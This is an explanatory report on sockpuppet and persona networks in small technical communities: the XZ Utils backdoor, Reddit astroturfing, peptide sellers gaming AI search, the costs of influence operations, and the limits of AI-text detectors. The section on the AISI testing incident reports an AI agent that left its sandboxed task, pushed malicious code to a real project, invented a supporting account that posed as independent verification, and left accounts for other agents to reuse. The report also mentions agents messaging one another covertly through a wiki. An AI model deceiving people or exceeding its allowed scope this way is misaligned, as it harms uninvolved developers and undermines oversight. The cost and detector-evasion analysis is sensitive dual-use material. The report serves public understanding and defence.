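A company may also have a stake in what it reports. In June, OpenAI reported on accounts that had attacked it and on a campaign against data centres, which its business needs. It describes data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of foreign attempts to turn the public against them. OpenAI also says that the debate is legitimate and that worries about energy prices predate the campaign, and a Category One rating hardly exaggerates the threat. Still, opponents of a local data centre could fairly worry that such a report makes their objections look foreign. They also cannot check the attribution, because it rests largely on prompts that only OpenAI holds.

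None of the ten operations in the table targeted a small expert forum, and neither did the networks that Meta and Anthropic described. The closest case is "Silver Lining Playbook", a separate operation from February. Users probably based in China posed as a consulting firm and asked ChatGPT which online forums American economics and finance professionals use. They then drafted emails offering state officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. OpenAI compares this to how foreign intelligence services recruit people. It found no evidence that any target had replied, and it did not report any posts on the forums.

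The organisations that publish takedowns watch their own models or the largest platforms, so a count of zero for small expert communities is not reassuring. Even a successful network on one forum would fall in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. A volunteer moderator who bans six suspicious accounts may post a short notice to the members, or nothing.

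## Has it happened in small technical communities?

Platforms and AI providers rarely look at small forums, so the known cases come from other people: a programmer who reread a mailing list, a blogger, the moderators of a subreddit, and a government laboratory whose own test went wrong. Only one of the four cases below is confirmed to involve a language model running false accounts that supported each other. It happened by accident in the laboratory's test, and the target rejected what the accounts were pushing.

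| Case | Accounts | Aim | Who noticed | Outcome | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, a compression project, 2021–2024 | "Jia Tan" and at least three apparent sockpuppets | Control of the project, then a backdoor | A developer who found the backdoor | The attacker gained control and released the backdoor | None |
| UI Bakery posts in several subreddits | Five or more | Promoting a software product | A blogger | Some accounts banned, other posts still up | Weak |
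| r/Biohackers, 2026 | Unknown | Selling peptides and hormones, partly through AI search answers | The moderators | New standalone posts on both subjects banned | The moderators' word |
| myNetwork, an open-source program, July 2026 | Two GitHub accounts and several invented email senders | Getting malicious code accepted | A student from outside the project | The maintainer refused the code | Conclusive |

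### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems rely on. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help in the 2000s, and by 2021 he was maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. That October, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More good patches followed. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructed what happened next from the list's archive and the project's records.

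On 22 April 2022, three days after Jia Tan sent another patch, a stranger named Jigar Kumar complained that Jia Tan's work was not being accepted. Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by then. Over the next two months, Kumar and another stranger, Dennis Ens, sent six more messages, most of them pressing Collin to work faster or hand the project to somebody else. The timeline records no one else making these demands. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, "but the community desires more".

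Jia Tan never had to ask for anything because the other two did. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan used that access to hide a backdoor in a new release. On some widely used Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

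The attacker then needed Linux distributors to adopt the new version, and other accounts pressed for it. "Hans Jansen" asked the Debian project to update. That account had contributed a change in 2023 that the backdoor later relied on. Several other addresses with no history supported the request, and Debian updated two days later. The next day, the developer Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor, which was by then in test versions of Debian and Fedora.

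The network was exposed because Freund found a fault in the software, not because anyone noticed something odd about its members. People went back to the old emails only after that, and found that many of the addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Cox thinks somebody probably created them to push Collin into sharing control. As BTW Media points out, this is still a well-supported inference, and nobody has shown that one person or organisation was behind every identity. An address with no history might also belong to someone who values their privacy.

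The false supporters' contribution is harder to judge. Cox says that the pressure worked, and Collin did give way shortly after the worst of it. But Collin had already written on 19 May, after Kumar's first complaint but before the harshest emails, that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. He was overworked and had a competent, persistent volunteer, so he might have shared control anyway, and the emails may mostly have made him do it sooner.

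Nobody has shown that AI played any part. The pressure emails predate ChatGPT by at least five months, and some have mistakes that a language model would be unlikely to make, such as Kumar's "I very doubt to see 5.4.0 release this year". XZ is therefore a useful comparison for the later cases, because it shows what an operator could do with a few short messages and no AI.

Kumar and Ens's seven emails would have taken an afternoon to write, but building Jia Tan's reputation took eight months of real programming before Collin shared control. The attacker then waited another twenty months before planting the backdoor. Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches across several GitHub projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). A language model would have saved the attacker a great deal of work if it could write acceptable patches,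 but very little if it could only draft complaints.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the project's development records, concludes that it is still difficult to distinguish the behaviour of Jia Tan, the attacker's main account, from that of an enthusiastic volunteer, although the account's involvement in so many parts of the project might look unusual in retrospect. Most of the other GitHub accounts in the interactions the study examined dated from before 2021 and had credible histories. One exception was an account whose request led the project to move its website to GitHub, where Jia Tan controlled it.

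Somebody may have tried a quicker version of the same approach elsewhere. In April 2024, participants on Openwall's security mailing list discussed a series of emails to OpenJS, a foundation that supports JavaScript projects (Openwall, 2024). The emails, which had similar wording but different names, urged OpenJS to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and asked it to appoint the author or authors as maintainers. A participant noted an important difference from the XZ case, where Jia Tan had contributed for some time before seeking control. The OpenJS correspondents had hardly contributed at all, which gave the foundation an obvious reason for suspicion.

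### The UI Bakery posts

The real case most like the invented database forum involves UI Bakery, a tool for building a company's internal software. The evidence comes from one blog post, *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered*. Astroturfing is promotion disguised as spontaneous public enthusiasm. The blogger searched Reddit for the previous month's top posts about the product and found that the top five all came from accounts with very similar histories.

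The accounts were mostly three to six months old. They had first posted cat pictures or British memes, which earned them roughly 500 to 2,000 karma, the points Reddit gives for popular contributions. Then they posted about UI Bakery. Each post mentioned a competitor, often to say that it hadn't worked for the poster, and usually described a problem that UI Bakery had solved. The blogger says there were more than five such posts and that a few of the accounts had already been banned.

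The blogger does not accuse the company, and suggests that a contractor or a misguided junior employee might be responsible. No one else appears to have confirmed the campaign publicly, and UI Bakery does not appear to have replied to the post.

If one in five people who post about such software had a similar history, the chance that five genuine users would all fit this description would be about 1 in 3,000. If half of them did, it would be 1 in 32. Nobody knows the real share, and even a calculation using it would make the coincidence look less likely than it is, because the blogger described the pattern after seeing the accounts, and a person looking for something that five accounts have in common will usually find it. Still, cat pictures followed by enthusiasm for one particular business tool is a fairly specific pattern, and the bans suggest that somebody at Reddit or in the subreddits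 also found some of the accounts suspicious.

The evidence that AI wrote the posts is weaker. The blogger gave them to ChatGPT. According to ChatGPT, nearly all had the same five parts, a pattern "too consistent to be coincidence": a frustration, a reason it mattered, a competitor that fell short, UI Bakery, and an invitation to discuss. But the blogger describes no comparison with ordinary recommendations, and plenty of honest people recommend software in roughly that way. A copywriter with a template could also have written all of the posts. The accounts were plausibly part of coordinated promotion, but the blog post doesn't establish the claim in its title that AI agents ran them.

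The posts were also spread over several subreddits, so a regular in one of them might see only one post about UI Bakery, which would not look odd on its own. The blogger noticed the pattern by following keywords across all of Reddit, which few ordinary members have reason to do.

Unlike most of the posts in the takedown reports, these seem to have found an audience. By the time the blogger took screenshots, most of the accounts had risen to between 2,000 and 4,000 karma, which the blogger attributes to the success of their posts. Some of those votes could have come from the same operator's other accounts. The votes also don't show that anybody tried the product.

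The blogger suspects that the posts were also aimed at AI search tools. These tools often draw on Reddit, so a post that stays up might influence what a chatbot later recommends, regardless of how the subreddit's members react to it. The blogger considers the campaign a success for this reason, but reports no test of what any chatbot recommends. The moderators of r/Biohackers make the same allegation about an entire industry.

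### Peptide sellers in r/Biohackers

Members of r/Biohackers discuss supplements, experimental drugs and ways to live longer. Many know a lot about the subject, but the subreddit is not small. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes it as one of Reddit's most active communities in its field. In late May 2026, the subreddit's moderators banned new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a class of mostly injectable compounds that includes some approved drugs and many grey-market products. Members could still discuss both in weekly threads.

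The moderators said that companies selling these products had been posting covertly to influence AI search. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, explains that marketers call this "AI-engine optimization", or AEO. It extends the older practice of getting web pages to the top of Google's results. Reddit is among the sources that ChatGPT and Google's AI search cite most often, so if a company gets its name into the right thread, a chatbot may later repeat it.

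A moderator described to journalists how this works. An account asks a vague question on which people have strong opinions, such as whether the hype about vitamin D is justified. Many members reply, which the moderator believes makes AI tools more likely to pick up the thread. Other participants in the campaign mention a brand in a way that looks natural. On this account, most of the thread can be honest, and the members who argue in good faith provide the activity that makes the planted mention valuable.

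A seller might therefore fail to convince any member of r/Biohackers and still gain customers among people who have never visited it but ask a chatbot about peptides. Upvotes and surveys of members would not detect this. The journalists' reports do not measure the posts' effect on chatbots' answers, so the moderators may well be right about the sellers' intentions even if the tactic does not work.

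Nobody has published a count of the accounts or a list of the companies. TechSpot reports that moderators describe "warmed up" profiles, whose posting histories make them look like typical users, and that sellers pay some real people to take part. The campaigns in r/Biohackers may therefore mix fake accounts with paid members, in unknown proportions.

The moderators said that "AI usage" was flooding the subreddit, and one spoke of AI manipulation by vendors, but they published no evidence that would let others check which posts a model had written. Tools for such manipulation exist. Koebler quotes RedRover, a company that advertises "an army of agents" to publish blog content and Reddit posts, but does not link it to r/Biohackers. By May 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* had described companies using AI and purchased accounts to promote products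 on Reddit, then mainly to rank highly on Google.

One moderator told journalists that detection had become largely a matter of "pattern recognition". The moderator also worried, with good reason, about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. The moderators reported an explosion of interest in peptides, so many enthusiastic newcomers must be genuine, and they would look a lot like the sellers' accounts.

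Under the new rule, moderators don't have to judge individual accounts, but no member can start a separate discussion about peptides. The moderators accepted this restriction because of the risk to health. They had seen teenagers asking how to grow taller while sellers promoted products of doubtful origin. They also said they had first tried many of Reddit's own tools. Reddit told 404 Media that it uses human review and automated systems to find manipulative content and gives moderators tools for flagging likely spam accounts.

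### An AI agent that invented a supporter

The one case in which AI's role is certain comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, AISI was running a security challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that myNetwork, a real network scanner on the code-sharing site GitHub, was connected to the challenge. The agent offered the program's developers, who had nothing to do with the test, a code change that contained malicious software.

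Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the proposal and posted a public warning. According to a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2026), the agent's account insisted that the code was harmless. A second account then agreed. It appeared to belong to Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, but the same agent had created it. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that the agent planned Brandt's comment to look like independent feedback. The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

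This is synthetic consensus on the smallest possible scale. Three people seemed to be arguing about the code, and two of them were the same agent. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". That is one person's recollection, but it's also the only direct testimony in any of these cases about how a false supporter affected someone who was trying to judge the facts. (Collin's emails show that he felt under pressure, which is a different matter from doubting his own judgement.)

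SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help assess it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer who had created myNetwork agreed and refused the change "for security reasons". GitHub later suspended the false accounts. Demir assumed he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

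This was partly luck. Demir had no connection with the project. More than twenty employers had turned him down for internships that summer, and he was looking for software to work on to improve his CV. Even without Demir, the maintainer might have rejected the code, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

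Demir could also settle the argument by running the code. Readers of the database forum could test the database, but they can't check a persona's claim that a product worked well at its last company. The failure at myNetwork is therefore encouraging for communities that review code, but less so for those that exchange recommendations.

#### How often the agents did this

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Inventing a supporter was much rarer. AISI describes it as part of the most serious sequence of actions, which came from a single agent. The other actions included leaving public messages for other agents.

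Nine out of 43 is also an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in the same conditions, because the runs were not entirely independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct may have made another's more likely.

The conditions were unusual as well. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task by the intended route. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets with open internet access and no filters. The faulty instructions are only a partial explanation, since agents also acted this way in some runs with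 correct instructions. The agent came up with the false accounts unprompted, as a way of finishing its task.

It is less clear whether the agent understood that Demir and the maintainers were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for AISI and replayed it in simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

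Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43 and notes that the company's generally released models have the safeguards that AISI had disabled. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" and said that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although AISI published a separate analysis on the same day.

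AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But the incident weakens one reason for thinking that small projects are safe, that few people would bother to deceive them. The agent picked myNetwork by mistake, without a human choosing the target, while pursuing a goal unrelated to the project. The events in AISI's report, from the search for a target to the argument with Demir, span about a day and a half, whereas the XZ attacker took more than two years.

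### Suspicions that nobody can confirm

Members of technical communities suspect more persona networks than anyone has documented. In *The Web of Slop*, a maintainer of MCP Gateway, open-source software that connects AI systems to other tools, describes two comments posted within a few days of each other on the same feature request. The comments had the same structure, and neither account had any history in the project. The maintainer sees this as AI-driven astroturfing, and it may be, but two strangers who each asked a chatbot to help them write a useful comment could easily produce comments this similar.

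At myNetwork, suspicion became proof because AISI had the agent's own records, including its reasoning. In the XZ case, the backdoor proved that Jia Tan was malicious and gave people a reason to reread two-year-old emails. Without it, Kumar and Ens would probably still look like two rude, impatient users. Praise for a software product or a peptide contains no comparable evidence, so a commercial network could operate for years with nothing to expose it except a few people's sense that the posts sounded odd.

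None of this shows that such networks are common, though. Members who wrongly suspect a genuine newcomer seldom learn of their mistake. Sometimes an operator settles the question by confessing, as university researchers did after an experiment in which they secretly posted AI-written arguments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, but that is a large forum for general debate.

Even very conspicuous activity can go unexplained for a long time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months to DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki. They did this mostly to exchange messages with one another, not to persuade anybody. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported the story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

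## How much does it cost to run a persona network?

The operator of a persona network pays for text, accounts, the software and servers that connect them, and people to supervise the output. Building an account's reputation takes months and adds to the cost. Language models have made the text extremely cheap. The other costs have fallen less, and on an expert forum the cost of building a reputation may well be the largest, although nobody has measured it. Most of the known prices come from large platforms and political operations.

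### The price of 18,000 comments

Suppose an operator runs 20 personas that each post five comments a day for 180 days, or 18,000 comments in all. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. For each comment, the model might read 3,000 tokens (the persona's biography, some earlier posts and the current thread) and write 300. The campaign would then use 54 million input tokens and 5.4 million output tokens.

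Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the input costs $432 and the output $216, for a total of $648. With Anthropic's cheapest model, the total is $8.10 at the prices listed in *Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI charges similar rates, and the total is $810 with its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, and $8.10 with its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna.

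The best estimate of what human writers cost comes from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), which uses job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda firms. The firms' staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts per hour. Across those ranges, a post costs $0.44 on average.

| Writer | Cost per comment | Cost of 18,000 |
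|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.00045 | $8.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.036 | $648 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.045 | $810 |
| Human, Musser's lowest estimate | $0.06 | $1,080 |
| Human, average estimate | $0.44 | $7,920 |
| Human, highest estimate | $1.91 | $34,380 |

Fable 5.2 costs about a twelfth as much as the average human writer, but more than half as much as the fastest and worst-paid one. It could lose its advantage over that writer if it reasons at length before answering, as many models do, because providers generally charge for reasoning as output. If Fable 5.2 used 2,000 reasoning tokens per comment, the bill would rise by $1,440 to about $2,090, while Haiku's would rise by only $18. An operator could offset some of this increase, because Anthropic charges much less for input that the model has recently processed, such as a biography that appears in every prompt.

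### The person who checks the drafts

These totals assume that the operator posts whatever the model writes. Musser thought this unlikely for most campaigns and modelled a person who reviews each draft, refining an inequality from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). On this model, using AI is cheaper than human writing when

(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

The right-hand side is the cost of a human-written post, which is the hourly wage, w, divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour, L. On the left, α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, IC is the model's cost per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts that the reviewer throws away.

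At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts an hour, reviewing is six times faster than writing, and the model costs about a cent per draft. A human-written post then costs 36 cents, and a reviewed draft costs 7 cents. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, each published post costs a little over 9 cents. Over 10,000 random combinations of values, the share of usable drafts at which AI broke even with human writing averaged about a quarter, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

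The usable share is an assumption that Musser varied freely. As a rough guide, Musser cited one experiment in which 16 of 18 propaganda articles by GPT-3 were at least relevant to the intended claim. The reviewing speeds came from studies of programmers using AI to complete code, a task that may not resemble checking a forum post for tone and accuracy.

Later price cuts change this result only slightly. Musser used a GPT-4 price of $60 per million tokens, 120 times the current output price of Haiku 5.5, but even then the reviewer accounted for most of the cost. At the midpoint values, a free model would lower the break-even share only from 19% to 17%. Better drafts save more, especially if they let the operator do without the reviewer.

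If a quarter of the drafts were unusable, somebody would have to check 24,000 drafts to get the 18,000 comments in the example. At 40 seconds each (the midpoint speed), this would take 267 hours and cost about $1,460. That is more than the cost of Fable 5.2, which rises to $864 with the discarded drafts included. An operator can skip the review but then risks posting the model's notes to its user, as accounts in the network that Linvill and Warren found on X did.

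In forty seconds, a reviewer can notice a stray note but can't check a claim about query planning. Suppose instead that a database engineer charges $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each draft. The review would then cost $72,000. These rates are invented, but at any realistic rates, expert review would cost far more than generating the text.

Musser also considered whether AI providers could make misuse expensive by banning operators. Opening a new account after a ban might take half an hour to two hours of a low-paid worker's time, or about $7 on average. If no other model were available and three quarters of drafts were usable, a provider would have to catch about 4% of outputs to drive an operator back to human writers. If the operator could switch to an open model that was nearly as good, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign that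 saved $3 million by using AI.

### Accounts, likes and automation

Large platforms usually verify a new account by sending a code to a phone, so an operator with many personas needs many phone numbers. Some vendors specialise in supplying them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index of these vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

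The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) summarises a year of this data. A verification cost $0.08 on average in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and photo ID rules apply. Twenty verifications would cost $5.20 in the US and just under $100 in Japan, though some would fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another.

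Operators can also buy ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found that an account cost an average of about one euro cent on Instagram and X, seven to nine cents on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, and 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. Engagement cost less, at an average of about a quarter of a cent per item. The researchers paid €252 for 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares on their own test posts.

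However, five weeks after the purchase, the average platform had removed half of the accounts that delivered this engagement, with shares ranging from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. If a network lost half its accounts every five weeks, fewer than one of the 20 personas would survive for 180 days. Carefully run personas would probably last longer than accounts that sell likes in bulk. But a replacement costs a few cents and has no history, so the purchase price is a poor guide to what an account is worth.

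Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts ready to run advertisements cost considerably more than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube. Neither they nor the Cambridge researchers priced an account with a good record on an expert forum. Registering a new account may cost nothing, since many independent forums ask only for an email address.

The software that connects a model to accounts is also easy to obtain. In the NATO centre's study, the researchers used commercial tools. GPT-4o wrote posts, other AI tools made images and videos, and a scheduling service published everything on the platforms they were testing. Nobody had to intervene after set-up. The test covered only publishing, which is simpler than following a technical discussion for six months and answering the people who reply.

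### Free models and stolen access

Some operators pay nothing per comment because they run the model themselves. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether small models running on consumer hardware could write such comments. Four models each played eight political personas in 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, replying once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies with no refusals.

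In another run, a small model then graded how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics. All four models averaged around four out of five, and the scores depended more on the persona than on the model. The grader was one of the four models, which could have biased the scores, but it gave its own replies the lowest average.

The models were worse at following the length instruction. When they replied directly to original posts, none came within 20% of the 300-character target more than a quarter of the time. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and no human graded them. Because the topics were political, the results show that a small model can sound consistently sarcastic or far-left. They don't show that it can sound like someone who has run a database for ten years.

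Running a model locally saves little money, since Haiku 5.5 can write 18,000 comments for $8.10. The main advantage of a local model is that no company sees the prompts. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories*, Olejnik's summary for general readers, argues that serious operators will avoid hosted models for this reason. Many of the operators who were caught had used ChatGPT anyway.

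Operators can also avoid paying for a model by stealing access to one. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (2026) describes "Patriot Bait", a campaign by one Russian-speaking man who ran a Telegram channel while posing as a patriotic American veteran. He used 73 probably stolen API keys for Google's Gemini. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense, so his model costs were close to zero. Gemini wrote his posts and did much of his technical work, including setting up servers and fixing code.

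The man still had to supervise the system. It normally sent him each post for approval, though he could turn this off. After one 16-hour working session, he came back to find that it had been posting every 20 minutes through the night and that Russian slang had appeared in the English. He then had to fix it with Gemini.

Trend Micro concludes that AI has drastically cut the resources such operations need. That seems right about labour, but the man opened the channel in February 2021 and ran it without AI for more than four years, mostly forwarding other people's posts and linking to news stories. It had about 17,000 subscribers when investigators found it. Trend Micro does not say how many of them joined after he began using AI in September 2025, so he may have gained more of them in those four years than with Gemini's help.

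His aim was fraud, and his financial returns were limited. He emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets and broke into 29 website administrator accounts, but his token sale was disrupted before it earned much. He also used a single persona to broadcast to an audience, rather than several personas that pretended to agree with each other.

### Does cheap text make influence cheap?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates, from two survey experiments and a simulation, that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. These figures include the cost of getting the message to voters. The saving is about a quarter to a half, whereas the text in the 18,000-comment example became roughly 10 to 1,000 times cheaper, depending on the model. The paper also found traditional campaigning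 much easier to scale, because a campaign cannot easily get large numbers of people to talk to its chatbot.

A small forum is different, because members who skim every thread will see a persona's posts without the operator paying to promote them. But the text was never a large expense there either. If thirty people post on a forum in a month, members would immediately notice twenty personas adding 100 comments a day. Six personas posting twice a week would be more plausible, and over 26 weeks they would need only 312 comments. Human writers would charge $137 for these at Musser's average rate, while generating them with Fable 5.2 would cost about $11. The $126 saving is unlikely to decide whether a software vendor deceives its customers.

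The saving is larger if the writer has to be an expert. If a database engineer charged $10 a comment, the 312 comments would cost $3,120, and the vendor would also have to find an engineer willing to write them. A language model that knows enough about databases could remove both obstacles.

#### Knowledge

A model as capable as Fable 5.2 can probably answer most questions on a database forum competently. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, with tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE, a difficult programming test. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, it scored 41.3%, up from its predecessor's 17.9%.

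Good answers can cost more than 3.6 cents, though. To solve a hard problem, an agent might read half a million tokens of documentation and test results and write 50,000 tokens of code and notes, which would cost $6 on Fable 5.2. That is still far less than an hour of an engineer's time, but the model is hosted, so its provider can see the operator's prompts. An operator could keep prompts secret by using Olejnik's small models, but nobody tested their expertise. He notes that operators with more money can run much larger open models on their own machines, so they may be able to get both secrecy and expertise.

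But a persona has no real past, however much the model knows. A model can explain correctly how to move a payments system onto a new database, but a persona's claim to have done it at a previous employer is false, and colleagues in a small profession might ask which employer. How often members of expert forums ask such questions is unknown.

#### Standing

Where members mostly ignore usernames, as Hwang and Foote's interviewees did, a persona may need no reputation. A useful comment from a new account could count for as much as one from a regular, so the six-persona network might really need only tens of dollars and a few hours of somebody's attention a month.

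Where a community tracks reputation, an operator has to wait to earn it. Jia Tan, the false volunteer in the XZ case, contributed for eight months before gaining any control, and cheaper tokens would not have shortened that time. But a model could have written many of the patches, freeing the attacker to do the same in other projects at once. AI may therefore reduce the labour of building a reputation much more than the delay. An operator who starts twenty personas on the same day waits no longer than one who starts a single persona, which makes patient operators more dangerous and gives communities a reason to consider entry barriers.

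Large organisations still seem to rely on many people, such as the 300 operators in the Chinese police user's province. This may be partly bureaucratic habit. Musser points out that a department whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to automate, and that maintaining many false accounts can cost more than writing for them.

No published study has run a model-written account on an expert forum, with the members' consent, to measure how many months and how much human help it needs before regulars trust it. High test scores show that the account could give good answers, but an operator can't use them to predict how long it will take before a maintainer shares control of a project or an engineer takes the account's word about a product.

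## Can the writing give the accounts away?

In 2023, researchers found fox8, a network of Twitter accounts, because some of its posts contained stray chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model". *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) still uses the fox8 accounts to test detectors, but warns that bots that revealed themselves so openly were relatively easy to spot.

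Without such slips, an investigator has to work from the style of the writing. Detectors are now very good at recognising long, unedited text written by a language model, but they are less reliable on the short technical posts common on expert forums. Also, a moderator who knows only that a model wrote six posts cannot tell whether one person or six people prompted it.

### How predictable the words are

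A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Anyone can therefore run a finished post through a model and measure how well the model would have predicted it. For a post of N tokens, the average log-likelihood is

LL = (1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

and the perplexity is exp(−LL). If the model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it gave them one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. The simplest detector flags any post below some threshold.

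But some human text is predictable too. A standard database query or a common error message has low perplexity whoever typed it. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes several refinements. DetectGPT measures how the text's probability changes under small alterations, since almost any change to a model's own output tends to make it less likely. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with a baseline computed from two models, which partly corrects for subjects where text is hard for any model to predict.

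All these methods average over the tokens in a post, so they work less well on short posts. If the tokens were independent, the random error in the average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so a post of 25 tokens would have four times the error of a post of 400.

Detectors of AI text perform poorly on social media posts. Researchers often score them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested fourteen set-ups on short posts about disasters, including Binoculars and language models asked directly whether a post was AI-written. The AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. With thresholds strict enough to keep false alarms low, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested Binoculars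 on posts that imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. It did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.67 overall and 0.78 on posts of more than 150 characters.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that is given many texts labelled as human or AI and learns whatever separates the two. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within it.

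Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared all three commercial tools with an open-source classifier. The test texts included Amazon and restaurant reviews, which are about as close as any test has come to product recommendations on a forum. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%, while the other two commercial tools performed poorly on very short samples. BFI's research brief on the study, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, so a volunteer moderator's choice of a free detector could matter a great deal.

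Newer models have not escaped the best detectors, at least in long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used more than 36,000 documents with an average length of about 750 words. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked who had written each text, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well, for $27 per thousand documents against $376 for Pangram. (One of the authors works for Pangram's maker, which makes the price comparison easier to believe.)

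Language models did badly as judges of disaster posts but very well here. The models that Desai and colleagues tested are much stronger, but the texts were also far longer than a post of a sentence or two, so either difference could explain the better results. A forum needs results for texts of intermediate length, such as a technical answer of 60 words with a code sample.

#### Technical, imitative and edited text

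The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed almost nothing when a model wrote from a basic prompt. When the model had seen five passages by a particular author and tried to match the style, Pangram missed 10% of the texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing accounted for 25 of Pangram's 30 misses, and the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the texts in that category. Perhaps scientists' prose leaves less room for personal habits, which makes it easier for a model to match. If so, careful answers about databases may be hard to detect for the same reason.

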